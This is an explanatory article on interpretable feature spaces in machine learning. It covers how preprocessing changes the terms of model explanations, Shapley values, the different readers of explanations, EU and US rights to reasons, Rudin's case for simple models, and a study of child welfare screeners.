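# Interpretable Feature Spaces: Explaining Machine-Learning Models in the User's Terms

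## What a feature space is and why one system has several

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples and then uses to make predictions about new cases, such as a loan application, a patient or a house. People who act on these predictions often want to know why the model made them, and researchers have built many methods to explain them. Most of these methods describe a prediction in terms of the model's inputs. Those inputs are seldom in the form a loan officer or doctor would use, because developers rescale, recode and recombine data before they train a model on it.

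An *interpretable feature space* is the data format that the people receiving an explanation understand most easily. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) named the idea in *The Need for Interpretable Features* after working on five applications, including child welfare screening, cybersecurity and predicting complications after heart surgery. In all five, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

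### One prediction, explained twice

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, a paper about a software library of that name, imagine an estate agent who is helping a client put in a winning offer for a house. The agent has a model trained on the California Housing dataset, in which each row describes one block of houses, and the model predicts the block's median price. The agent asks which facts about the block raised or lowered the prediction. The same answer can take two forms:

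| In the model's format | In the agent's terms |
|---|---|
| `longitude` −122.41 and `latitude` 37.73 | Neighbourhood: San Bruno |
| `ocean_prox_inland` 0.00 and `ocean_prox_nearbay` 1.00 | Ocean proximity: near bay |
| `median_income` 1.23 | Median income: $34,231 |
| `population` 1703.0 | Population: 1,703 |
| `average_rooms` 5.14 | Average rooms per house: 5.14 |

In the charts the agent sees, each item has a bar showing how much it raised or lowered the predicted price. Both versions explain the same prediction from the same model. In the first, one coordinate raises the price and the other lowers it, which doesn't help someone decide what to bid. In the second, a single bar shows that being in San Bruno raised the price. Survey participants with little data expertise also rated explanations of the second kind as more useful.

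The last two rows of the table hardly differ. The problems are in the rows where a developer recoded or rescaled the data (proximity to the ocean, income) and in the row where the original data was already hard to read (the coordinates).

### Why developers change the data

A feature is one piece of information about a case, such as a block's median income. In a table of data, each case is a row and each feature a column. Most models do arithmetic on those columns, and that arithmetic has requirements that ordinary data does not meet. *Preprocessing data*, a chapter in the manual for the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes most of the standard remedies.

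A category such as "near bay" has no numerical value. A developer could number the categories 0, 1, 2, but many models would treat them as ordered. *One-hot encoding* avoids this by replacing the column with one yes-or-no column per category. Zytek and colleagues illustrated it in 2022 with a dataset of forest patches, each in one of four wilderness areas: Rawah, Neota, Comanche Peak or Cache la Poudre. A patch in Comanche Peak gets the values 0, 0, 1, 0.

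*Standardising* puts features on a similar scale. Without it, a feature that varies over thousands can dominate the fitting and keep the model from learning much from one that varies over fractions. The developer subtracts the column's mean from each value and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. In Inria's *The California housing dataset*, block population has a mean of about 1,425 and a standard deviation of about 1,132, so a block of 1,703 people gets a value of (1,703 − 1,425) / 1,132, or roughly 0.25.

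Many models also fail when values are missing, so developers fill them in, which is called *imputation*. They often use the column's mean. If three blocks average 4, 5 and 6 rooms per house and a fourth has no entry, the fourth gets a 5. Unless the developer adds a flag, the finished table doesn't show that this 5 is a guess rather than a measurement.

*Binning* replaces a number with a range. With equal-width bins, forest patches at 3,123 and 3,179 metres both fall into the band from 2,525 to 3,192 metres. Binning loses detail, but it can help a linear model, which can only fit a straight line to raw elevation. If each band has its own one-hot column, the model can give each band its own weight and so approximate a curve.

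*Principal component analysis* produces the features that are hardest to describe in ordinary language. It replaces a set of features with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible, which lowers the risk that the model will memorise chance patterns in its training data. For two standardised features that tend to rise and fall together, the first component is their sum divided by the square root of two, so a case with values 1.0 and 0.6 scores about 1.13. In the forest data, the patch at 3,179 metres has a first component of −1.965 and a second of 2.265. These values have no units and don't correspond to anything a forester could measure directly.

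### The four feature spaces

A *feature space*, as Zytek and colleagues define it in the *Pyreal* paper, is data in a specific format that serves a specific purpose. They distinguish four, and show how the location of one block might look in each:

| Feature space | Purpose of the format | Location of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The form in which the data first arrives | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
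| Model-ready | What the model needs in order to predict | `neighborhood_is_oceanview` = True |
| Algorithm-ready | What the explanation algorithm needs as input | Neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | What the readers find most useful or natural | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The interpretable space can differ from the original one, so undoing the preparation steps is not always enough. It works for proximity to the ocean, but for location it gives a pair of coordinates, and someone still has to look up the name of the neighbourhood. A preparation step can also make data easier to read. In an example from the scikit-learn manual, binning turns the ages 0.2, 2, 15, 25 and 97 into infant, kid, teen, adult and senior citizen.

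Whether a format is interpretable depends on the reader. Zytek (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* develops the scheme further, calls the interpretable space "especially subjective" because different groups will find different formats clear. An engineer debugging the model may well want the standardised values, in which case the interpretable and model-ready spaces are the same for that reader.

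Most explanation algorithms work on the same data as the model, but some need a separate algorithm-ready space because they alter the data in ways that break its format. One of these is *permutation feature importance*, which measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the cases and recording how much worse the predictions become.

Suppose three blocks lie in Oceanview, the Mission and the Marina, and the data has a one-hot column for each neighbourhood. Shuffling only the Oceanview column may move its single 1 from the first block to the second, which leaves the first block in no neighbourhood and the second in two. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's errors on them are poor evidence of how much it relies on location. Shuffling a single column of neighbourhood names avoids the problem because each block still has exactly one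 neighbourhood. The software then one-hot encodes the shuffled names before running the model.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by explaining the preparation steps and the model as one unit, so that the explanation refers to the original features. Zytek points out that many explanation algorithms do not allow this, or become slower or less accurate when used this way. It also would not have helped the estate agent much, since the original features include latitude and longitude.

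### Feature contributions and Shapley values

A *global* explanation describes how the model predicts in general, for instance by ranking the features it relies on most. A *local* explanation, such as the agent's chart, explains one prediction about one case. Each bar in the chart shows a *feature contribution*, the signed amount by which one feature moved the prediction away from a baseline, typically the model's average prediction.

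Dividing a prediction among features is harder than it sounds, because what a feature adds can depend on what is already known. A high income might raise the predicted price a lot in one neighbourhood and hardly at all in another. The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out the revenue that several players earned together. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, set out how it applies to predictions. Written as an average over orders, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

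$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[\, v(B_{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_{\pi}) \,\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders π of the features. $B_{\pi}$ is the group of features that come before *i* in the order π, and *v* of a group is the model's expected output when only the values of that group's features are known. If the features are added one at a time, the formula gives each feature the average of what it adds to the expected output over all possible orders.

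A model predicts a price, in thousands of dollars, from two features, location and income. The expected price is 200 when neither is known, 260 when only location is known, 190 when only income is known, and 240 when both are known. Location raises the expected price by 60 if it is added first and by 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. Income lowers it by 10 if added first and by 20 if added second, so its Shapley value is −15. The two values sum to 40, the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and this equality holds for any number of features.

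The formula takes the list of features as given. If location enters as two coordinates, the formula splits the credit for location between them. Hwang and colleagues describe a similar problem with one-hot columns. An explanation may attribute a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer partly to `smoker=no` being 1 and partly to `smoker=yes` being 0, presenting one fact as two reasons. The agent's first chart has the same flaw, with one bar for being near the bay and another for not being inland.

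The format of a single feature can also change an explanation. Hwang and colleagues used SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, to explain a model's prediction of one person's income. Age ranked first among the reasons. When they sorted ages into 12 equal-width bins, replaced each person's age with the median of their bin, and ran SHAP again on the same model, age fell to fifth.

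*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a broader test on a different income dataset, again with a frozen model, using two ways of binning age and three numbers of bins. The predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people, but a large majority received a materially different SHAP explanation. Some of that shift reflects a real change in what the model computed, because changing a person's age from 30 to 34 gives the model a slightly different input. Still, the choice of format clearly affects more than the labels. These experiments changed the data before computing the explanation. Converting a finished explanation into other terms is a separate operation with its own rules.

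### The distinction in general form

Four spaces are enough for tables. With images the gap is wider, since the inputs are thousands of pixel values and no single pixel means anything to a person. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, state the difficulty in a way that covers both cases. They view the state of a model as a vector space $E_m$. Its basis vectors, the building blocks from which every state is a combination, correspond to data such as input features and neural activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce on the way to an answer. Humans work in a different space $E_h$, whose basis vectors correspond to "an unknown set of human-interpretable concepts". An interpretation of the model is then a function from the first space to the second:

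$$g : E_m \to E_h$$

When *g* is linear, they call this linear interpretability. They do not require *g* to be perfect. It may fail to explain some aspects of $E_m$, and it will never cover every concept in $E_h$.

Looking up a neighbourhood from its coordinates is a function of this type, and it is easy because the neighbourhoods are already mapped. Images are harder because the relevant concepts are "unknown". A developer can ask an estate agent which facts about a house matter, but nobody has a list of the concepts by which people recognise a zebra. Kim and colleagues therefore let users define a concept, such as "striped", with a set of example pictures. Their $E_m$ includes activations as well as inputs, so it is larger than the model-ready feature space, which holds only inputs.

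*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, contains an earlier version of the distinction. It separates the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation" of the same case. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation refers only to whether a given word is present. For an image, the interpretable representation records which patches of similar pixels are present and which have been replaced with grey.

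LIME also needs a mapping in the opposite direction to *g*. It deletes words or greys out patches in the readable version, rebuilds a full input from what remains, and records how the model's output changes. Any given choice of terms will be unable to explain some of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is everywhere in the picture.

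The human space may lack the right concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machine and human concepts overlap only in part, and that people will need new words for some of the rest. They give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised top players and seemed to follow a pattern that no human had thought of. They assume the mismatch and do not try to prove it. They also cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. If that generalises, the set of terms a reader understands can grow, at least when the reader is an expert with time to study.

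### Readable features and simple models

Researchers often call a model interpretable when its form is simple enough to follow, as with a short linear regression or a small decision tree. But a model can have a simple form without having an interpretable feature space. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as 2.1 + 0.8 × (first component) − 0.3 × (second component). A reader can do the sum by hand but can't tell from it whether an extra bedroom would raise the predicted price.

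The child welfare model that Zytek and colleagues described in 2022 was a linear regression with more than 400 features. Most of the confusion and distrust among the staff who used it came from the features, and comparatively little from the details of the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Developers had picked these features by hand and written them in plain English, so they already counted as interpretable by the standards of much of the literature.

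An explanation can also be too long to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model "may or may not be interpretable", because no one can take in hundreds or thousands of weights, however clear each one is. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that readers can follow an explanation in ordinary sentences only if they understand the features it cites. They therefore have people rate each feature for clarity before training, so that the model itself uses features that people can understand.

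Readable terms do not simplify the model either. The estate agent who sees "San Bruno" on the chart knows how much the location changed this one prediction. But the model may still be a forest of a thousand decision trees, and the agent cannot tell from the chart what it would predict for the next block.

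## Deciding whether an explanation should leave the model's own terms

Translating an explanation into the user's terms takes work, and a careless translation can misdescribe the model. A developer could instead give everyone the same chart in the model's format and expect them to learn to read it. The arguments against this, many of which predate modern machine learning, concern the vocabulary of explanations, the purposes people have for them, the differences between readers, and the need to hold institutions to account.

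### Lessons from expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s many AI programs were *expert systems*, which reached conclusions by applying rules that specialists had supplied. One of them, a Stanford program called MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. When a user asked "why?", it displayed the rule it was using in near-English with ordinary medical terms, so the vocabulary of its explanations posed no obvious problem.

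When William Clancey tried to teach with the rules of MYCIN, a medical expert system, he found that a rule could be clear and still leave out the reason for it. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't mention that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth, and a student who doesn't know this can't judge when to break the rule. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. Its author had added the age test so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the rule didn't include that reason.

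William Swartout worked on a program that helped doctors set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The usual way to explain such a program was to convert its code into English. But some steps were there only because the computer needed them and meant nothing to a doctor, and the code didn't include the medical reasons for the others. Swartout's system XPLAIN (1983) therefore generated the code from a store of medical facts and principles, and recorded how it had done so. From that record it could explain why the dose should be lowered when a patient's blood calcium was high. Calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to fire on its own, which can lead to a fatal rhythm.

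Michael Wick and William Thompson took the separation of explanation from a program's own reasoning furthest in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992). They argued that traces of a program's steps suit the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it. Their system treated explanation as a separate problem with its own knowledge of the subject, and it could reorganise the program's reasoning or add supporting information. This gave the user a better argument, but not necessarily the one that had led the program to its answer.

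Standardised values and one-hot columns exist for the computer's benefit, like the steps that troubled Swartout. Changing the feature space hides them from the user without going as far as Wick and Thompson did, since it changes the explanation's terms but is supposed to preserve the account of what moved the prediction. It does not solve Clancey's problem, because a chart can show in plain words that being near the bay raised a predicted price without giving a reason why it should.

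### When people need an explanation at all

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people want reasons from a system that already performs well because the formal statement of the problem is usually incomplete. The model optimises a measure that leaves out some of what people care about. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without taking into account whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation can notice that adherence isn't among them.

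Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in a missile's tracked position and plan for it, but they can't do the same for a consideration that nobody wrote down. Doshi-Velez and Kim find such gaps in safety, where no one can list every way a complex system might fail; in fairness, which may be too abstract to encode; and in science, where the goal is knowledge and nobody has a formula for that.

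Some systems need no explanation, so there is no need to choose a format for one. Either their mistakes have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice for long enough to trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

Where there is a gap, the format of the features affects whether anyone finds it. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes a rule-based model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so did better. A hospital that followed the rule might have withdrawn the treatment that was protecting them. A doctor can catch this because the rule names asthma. If a developer had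 first merged asthma with a dozen other conditions into a principal component, the model could have learned much the same pattern, but a doctor reading its weights would probably have missed it.

### The vocabulary argument

Zytek and colleagues observe that explanations describe a model through its features, whether they list contributions, rank features by importance or draw a decision boundary. An explanation therefore can't be clearer than the features it uses, because someone who doesn't know what a feature refers to learns very little from being told that it mattered.

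Zachary Lipton had set a similar condition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where *decomposability* is one of three kinds of transparency. Sokol and Flach (2021) summarise it in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* as the requirement that a person be able to grasp each of the model's inputs, parameters and computations. Lipton pointed out that this disqualifies some models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs, even if their form is simple.

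The argument is sound for most methods used on tabular data, but it is weaker for explanations by example. If a program shows a doctor three earlier scans that the model treated as similar to the new one, the doctor can compare the scans without knowing any feature names.

An explanation can't be clearer than the features it uses, but it can still be confusing when every feature is easy to understand. One expert who reviewed the child welfare model understood that both parents' dates of birth were missing, but couldn't see why that would protect a child. American lenders have a similar difficulty when a scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car.

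Readers could learn the model's vocabulary instead of having explanations translated for them. An analyst who looked at the same model every day would probably get used to incomes expressed in standard deviations. Whether learning the vocabulary is reasonable depends partly on how much time the reader has, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as one of the ways tasks differ. A decision at a patient's bedside has to be quick, while a scientist may have hours or days. Someone who is refused credit once in five years has no reason to learn a lender's encoding. Even a daily user gains little by memorising a principal component, because it doesn't correspond to a familiar quantity.

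Researchers rarely dispute that interpretable features matter, but few have worked out what they are. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals in machine learning, human-computer interaction, computer vision and visualisation, and found 106 papers published since 2015 that mentioned machine learning together with "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. A search of the same venues for papers that mentioned machine learning and features in any context returned 13,104.

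| What the paper did | Papers (of 106) |
|---|---|
| Proposed a way to generate interpretable features | 49 |
| Discussed or asserted their importance | 47 |
| Mentioned them without elaboration | 47 |
| Gave any definition or measure, however brief | 30 |
| Relied on them for its own method to work | 18 |
| Measured with users how interpretable features were | 1 |

The categories overlap. Of the 49 papers that claimed to produce interpretable features, only 18 concretely defined those features. Seven papers defined them as features that people had chosen or built, or that resembled such features. Most of the 106 papers covered images, text, time series or the internal features of neural networks, and only 26 offered anything concrete about the inputs of tabular models.

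The only user measurement came from Yadav and colleagues. They gave 35 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each feature's definition and formula and asked them to compute its value for new data. This tests whether people can do a calculation. They might do it well for a principal component with few terms, even if a forester would learn nothing from that component about a patch of forest.

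The search relied on particular phrases, so it probably missed some relevant work that uses other terms, including research on "concepts". But 49 papers claimed a property and only one measured it with people, and the missed work can't explain a gap that large.

### Questions about a case and questions about the model

Developers usually use explanations to learn about the model, such as whether it has picked up a false pattern or whether a new feature is worth keeping. Decision makers want to know what to do about a particular person, house or network alert. To act on an explanation, they have to connect it with facts they can check, which aren't expressed in standard deviations.

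In the cybersecurity application that Zytek and colleagues describe, the model was designed to detect infected machines that try one computer-generated web domain after another until they reach the attacker. Its features summarized each machine's traffic, such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the domains. The analysts found the raw logs more useful because they needed to see which domains the machine had contacted to decide whether an attack was under way. Rewording the summaries would not have given them that information.

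Translating an explanation into readable terms hides the model's own format, which helps an analyst but can get in a developer's way. Suppose a model expects a block's population in standardised form, about 0.25 in this case, but a software fault passes it the raw figure of 1,703. The model will treat the block's population as more than 1,700 standard deviations above average. A chart in the model's format would reveal the error by showing 1,703 instead of 0.25, but a readable chart would show "Population: 1,703" with or without the fault.

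So purpose is a good reason to keep both formats, but it doesn't divide people neatly into two groups. Decision makers also have questions about the model, starting with whether to believe it. A doctor may want to know how often the model is wrong about elderly patients. Although that question is about the model, the doctor will still want ages given in years.

Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction between *functional* and *structural* understanding from Kulesza and colleagues. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply the same knowledge to other devices. Most decision makers need something closer to functional understanding. They need to know what the model responds to and when to overrule it, which doesn't require following its arithmetic.

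### Five kinds of reader

Zytek and colleagues sort the people who deal with a model by their goals, extending Preece and colleagues' (2018) list of four groups.

| Reader | What they mainly want | Format that usually suits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who build, test and deploy the model | To improve its performance | Model-ready |
| Theorists, who study machine learning itself | To understand how models work | Model-ready |
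| Ethicists, who examine fairness and accountability | To find out whether the model treats people properly | Either, depending on their goal and expertise |
| Decision makers, who use predictions in their work | To make a good decision about a case | Interpretable |
| Impacted users, whom the decisions affect | To understand a decision and perhaps argue against it | Interpretable |

Sokol and Flach argue more generally that clarity depends on the reader. They describe a spectrum of understanding, rather than a strict division between black boxes and other systems, and a system's place on it depends partly on what the observer already knows. A scoring formula can be transparent to the company that wrote it and opaque to everyone else.

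Du and colleagues apply the point to the format of explanations, objecting that researchers design them by their own intuition. A full list of feature importances satisfies developers, who can use it to find faults, but it overwhelms lay users. They recommend telling a rejected mortgage applicant either the two main reasons or what would have to change for the loan to be approved, such as the applicant's income rising from one figure to another. The second kind of explanation helps the applicant only if both figures are in dollars.

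One person can move between these roles. A developer whose own mortgage application is rejected becomes an impacted user but, unlike most impacted users, can read either format. Decision makers also differ in what they want. The child welfare screeners trusted their existing way of working and wanted the model to point out what they might have missed, so Zytek and colleagues concluded that the screeners needed features whose relevance they could see. Users who hope to learn something new about their field may accept a feature with a surprising connection to the outcome, as long as they can tell what the feature refers to.

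Ethicists are the hardest group to choose terms for. They include social scientists with no training in machine learning, who need readable terms, but an auditor who sees only the readable version has to trust whoever chose the terms. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that raises its estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending if the defendant is black. A dishonest developer could fold race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would no longer show the separate effect of race. Anyone checking for discrimination should therefore be able to examine the features the model received, with an expert's help if needed.

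### Reasons that people can contest

The argument from accountability starts from people's right to challenge decisions about them. To use that right, they need to be able to find something wrong with the decision, such as a false fact about themselves or a factor that should not have counted. They can't do this with reasons they don't understand, so an institution that owes people a chance to object also owes them reasons in their own terms.

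European law now follows this reasoning closely. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. It resisted disclosing more, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

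The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that this gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The judges wrote that the main purpose of this right is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without first understanding the reasons for it.

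The judgment requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and to let the person understand which of their personal data went into the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that people must also be able to see how the company used their data.

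The customer could understand the phrase "socio-demographic data" but could do nothing with it. To object, she needed to know that the company had used, say, her address, and that a different address would have changed the score. For someone contesting a decision, the best terms are often the plain facts on their file, which they can check and have corrected. A summary concept that suits a busy caseworker may be the wrong choice for the person the case is about.

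The court didn't order the company to show its method to the customer. If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't replace this review with a general exemption for trade secrets. A company may therefore need to explain the same decision in readable terms to the customer and in technical terms to the regulator.

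The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act extends to decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

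It has become uncertain when Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. According to National Law Review (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The revised text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A person who invoked it today could expect a dispute over whether it covers any system yet. Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though public authorities' systems must comply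 by August 2030.

The American duty is older and covers only credit. It comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* notes, governs how lenders communicate refusals and other *adverse actions*. A lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, amended it with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the notices: the end of liability for practices that merely have a discriminatory effect, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit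 programmes.

American credit law puts more weight on accuracy than on understanding. The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, even when an applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. Lenders also needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. These rules support naming features honestly but only partly support translating them. They are also hard to apply when lenders use heavily processed data. If a model scored a principal component, that component is the factor that counted, but it is hardly a specific reason, and naming one of the variables in it instead might misstate what the model did.

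The accountability argument is strong for impacted users, then, but it supports a more specific requirement than general readability. The terms must be intelligible and also lead back to facts the person could dispute.

### Rudin's objection

Much of this work starts with a complex model and explains it separately. Cynthia Rudin rejects that approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that institutions making serious decisions should use models that people can follow directly. She reasons that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. People relying on such explanations would therefore sometimes act on false reasons.

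She also denies that more complex models are usually more accurate when the data is a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. The model uses the same terms a judge would read, so the model-ready space and the interpretable space are the same and the explanation needs no translation.

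Linear models can often reach the same position even if the developer standardised the data. Suppose a model subtracts $5,000 from a block's price for each standard deviation of population. With the mean of 1,425 and standard deviation of 1,132 in the California data, the term for a block of *x* people is

$$-5000 \cdot \frac{x - 1425}{1132} \approx 6294 - 4.42\,x$$

The developer can add $6,294 to the model's constant and publish the rule as a reduction of $4.42 per resident. Every prediction stays the same apart from rounding, and the rule no longer uses standardised values. The same conversion also works for a principal component, but it spreads the component's weight over all the features that went into it. If there are hundreds of features, the result is exact but too long for anyone to take in.

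Researchers disagree about how often the simple model is good enough. Du and colleagues write that building interpretability into a model often makes it somewhat less accurate. Sokol and Flach think engineers are wrong to treat interpretability and accuracy as inherently incompatible. A developer can test this for a particular application by training both kinds of model on the data at hand and comparing them on cases neither has seen. If they perform equally well, Rudin is right about that application, and choosing the complex model creates an unnecessary translation problem.

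Finding a good simple model requires a table of data, features that are already meaningful, and enough developer time to search. Images don't meet the second condition because the inputs are pixels. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of training pictures, but the readable terms have to come from training. Some institutions also already have a complex model, or buy one from a company that won't replace it, and their staff have to keep using it to make decisions.

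Even a model with a simple form can confuse its users, as the child welfare regression did. Rudin could accommodate that case by requiring understandable features, as Rossberg and colleagues do, in addition to a simple form. But Zytek and colleagues warn that restricting a model to features that make sense to people may stop it from finding patterns nobody expected, some of which could be valuable to science.

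A caseworker, a parent and an auditor may also each need a different description of the same prediction, and the model's inputs can match only one of them. Even a simple model doesn't help people understand a prediction if its owner keeps the model secret. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are merely proprietary, and the Austrian credit score may well have been the second kind. An expert appointed by the Vienna court asked for a formula, a value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value, which sounds like an ordinary points-based scorecard. The customer couldn't contest the score because the company wouldn't explain it.

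### A rule for deciding

A developer can take the decision in this order:

1. If mistakes are cheap or long experience has shown the system to be reliable, and nobody has a legal right to reasons, skip the explanation.
2. If the reader is investigating the model itself and knows how the data was prepared, keep the model-ready terms.
3. If the reader has to act on a case or live with the result, use that reader's terms. Build the model on them if it predicts about as well that way, and translate if it doesn't.
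4. If the reader may contest the decision, choose terms that lead back to facts on their file, and keep the model-ready version for whoever reviews the complaint.

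## What user studies found about explanations in familiar terms

The case for using the reader's terms has so far rested on arguments and complaints from the field. Experiments can test it, but the answer depends on what they measure. Familiar terms could make people like an explanation more without helping them understand the model more accurately, and understanding it better may not necessarily improve their decisions. The studies closest to the question mostly measured which explanations people liked.

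### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do:

| Level | Who takes part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | They carry out the real task or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | They carry out a simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output from an explanation |
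| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers compute a score | Researchers count the features a model uses |

The first level gives the strongest evidence because it tests an explanation on the task it is meant to support, but it takes up specialists' time. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

They suggest several experiments for the second level. In a *forced choice*, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In *forward simulation*, they see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Both simulation tasks have right answers, so they test whether people have understood the model, whereas a forced choice only records a preference.

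Functionally grounded evaluation avoids the time and expense of a user study, but a score such as the number of features means little until researchers have shown that people do better with explanations that score well. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend it mainly for kinds of model already tested with people.

### Child welfare screeners

In *Sibyl*, one of the few studies with real experts, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing the child welfare model. These staff decide which reports of possible child abuse the county should investigate, and a team spends five to ten minutes on each case.

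The model was a *lasso regression*, a linear model fitted to push the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It used 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents and the outcomes of earlier reports, to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Staff saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 20. Three teams reviewed old cases with the usual case details and this score, but no explanation of it. They tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their own view. In an interview afterwards, one team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

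Zytek and colleagues designed a set of displays to go with the score and revised them with the screeners. They dropped one that showed similar past cases, because screeners are discouraged from judging a family by its resemblance to another. They tested the other four on 13 screeners and on 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience. Participants worked through up to seven simulated cases, which combined real, anonymised descriptions with artificial feature values. They decided whether to investigate, then named any displays that had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the non-experts 75.

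| Display | Helpful to screeners (% of analyses) | Helpful to non-experts (% of analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of each feature to this score | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Typical feature values among past cases with the same score | 20.5 | 8.0 |
| What-if tool for changing a feature and seeing the new score | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Overall importance of each feature to the model | 0 | 0 |

Contributions won easily, though probably partly because they were on the page that opened by default and screeners are used to deciding quickly. The result suggests that screeners want reasons about the case in front of them. It doesn't show that familiar terms helped, because all four displays described the features in much the same words.

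The evidence about terms comes from participants' comments. Some disliked features shown as statements labeled "true" or "false", and one asked for wording such as "no perpetrator named". For a child with no siblings, the revised tool shows "child does not have siblings" instead of "child has siblings: false".

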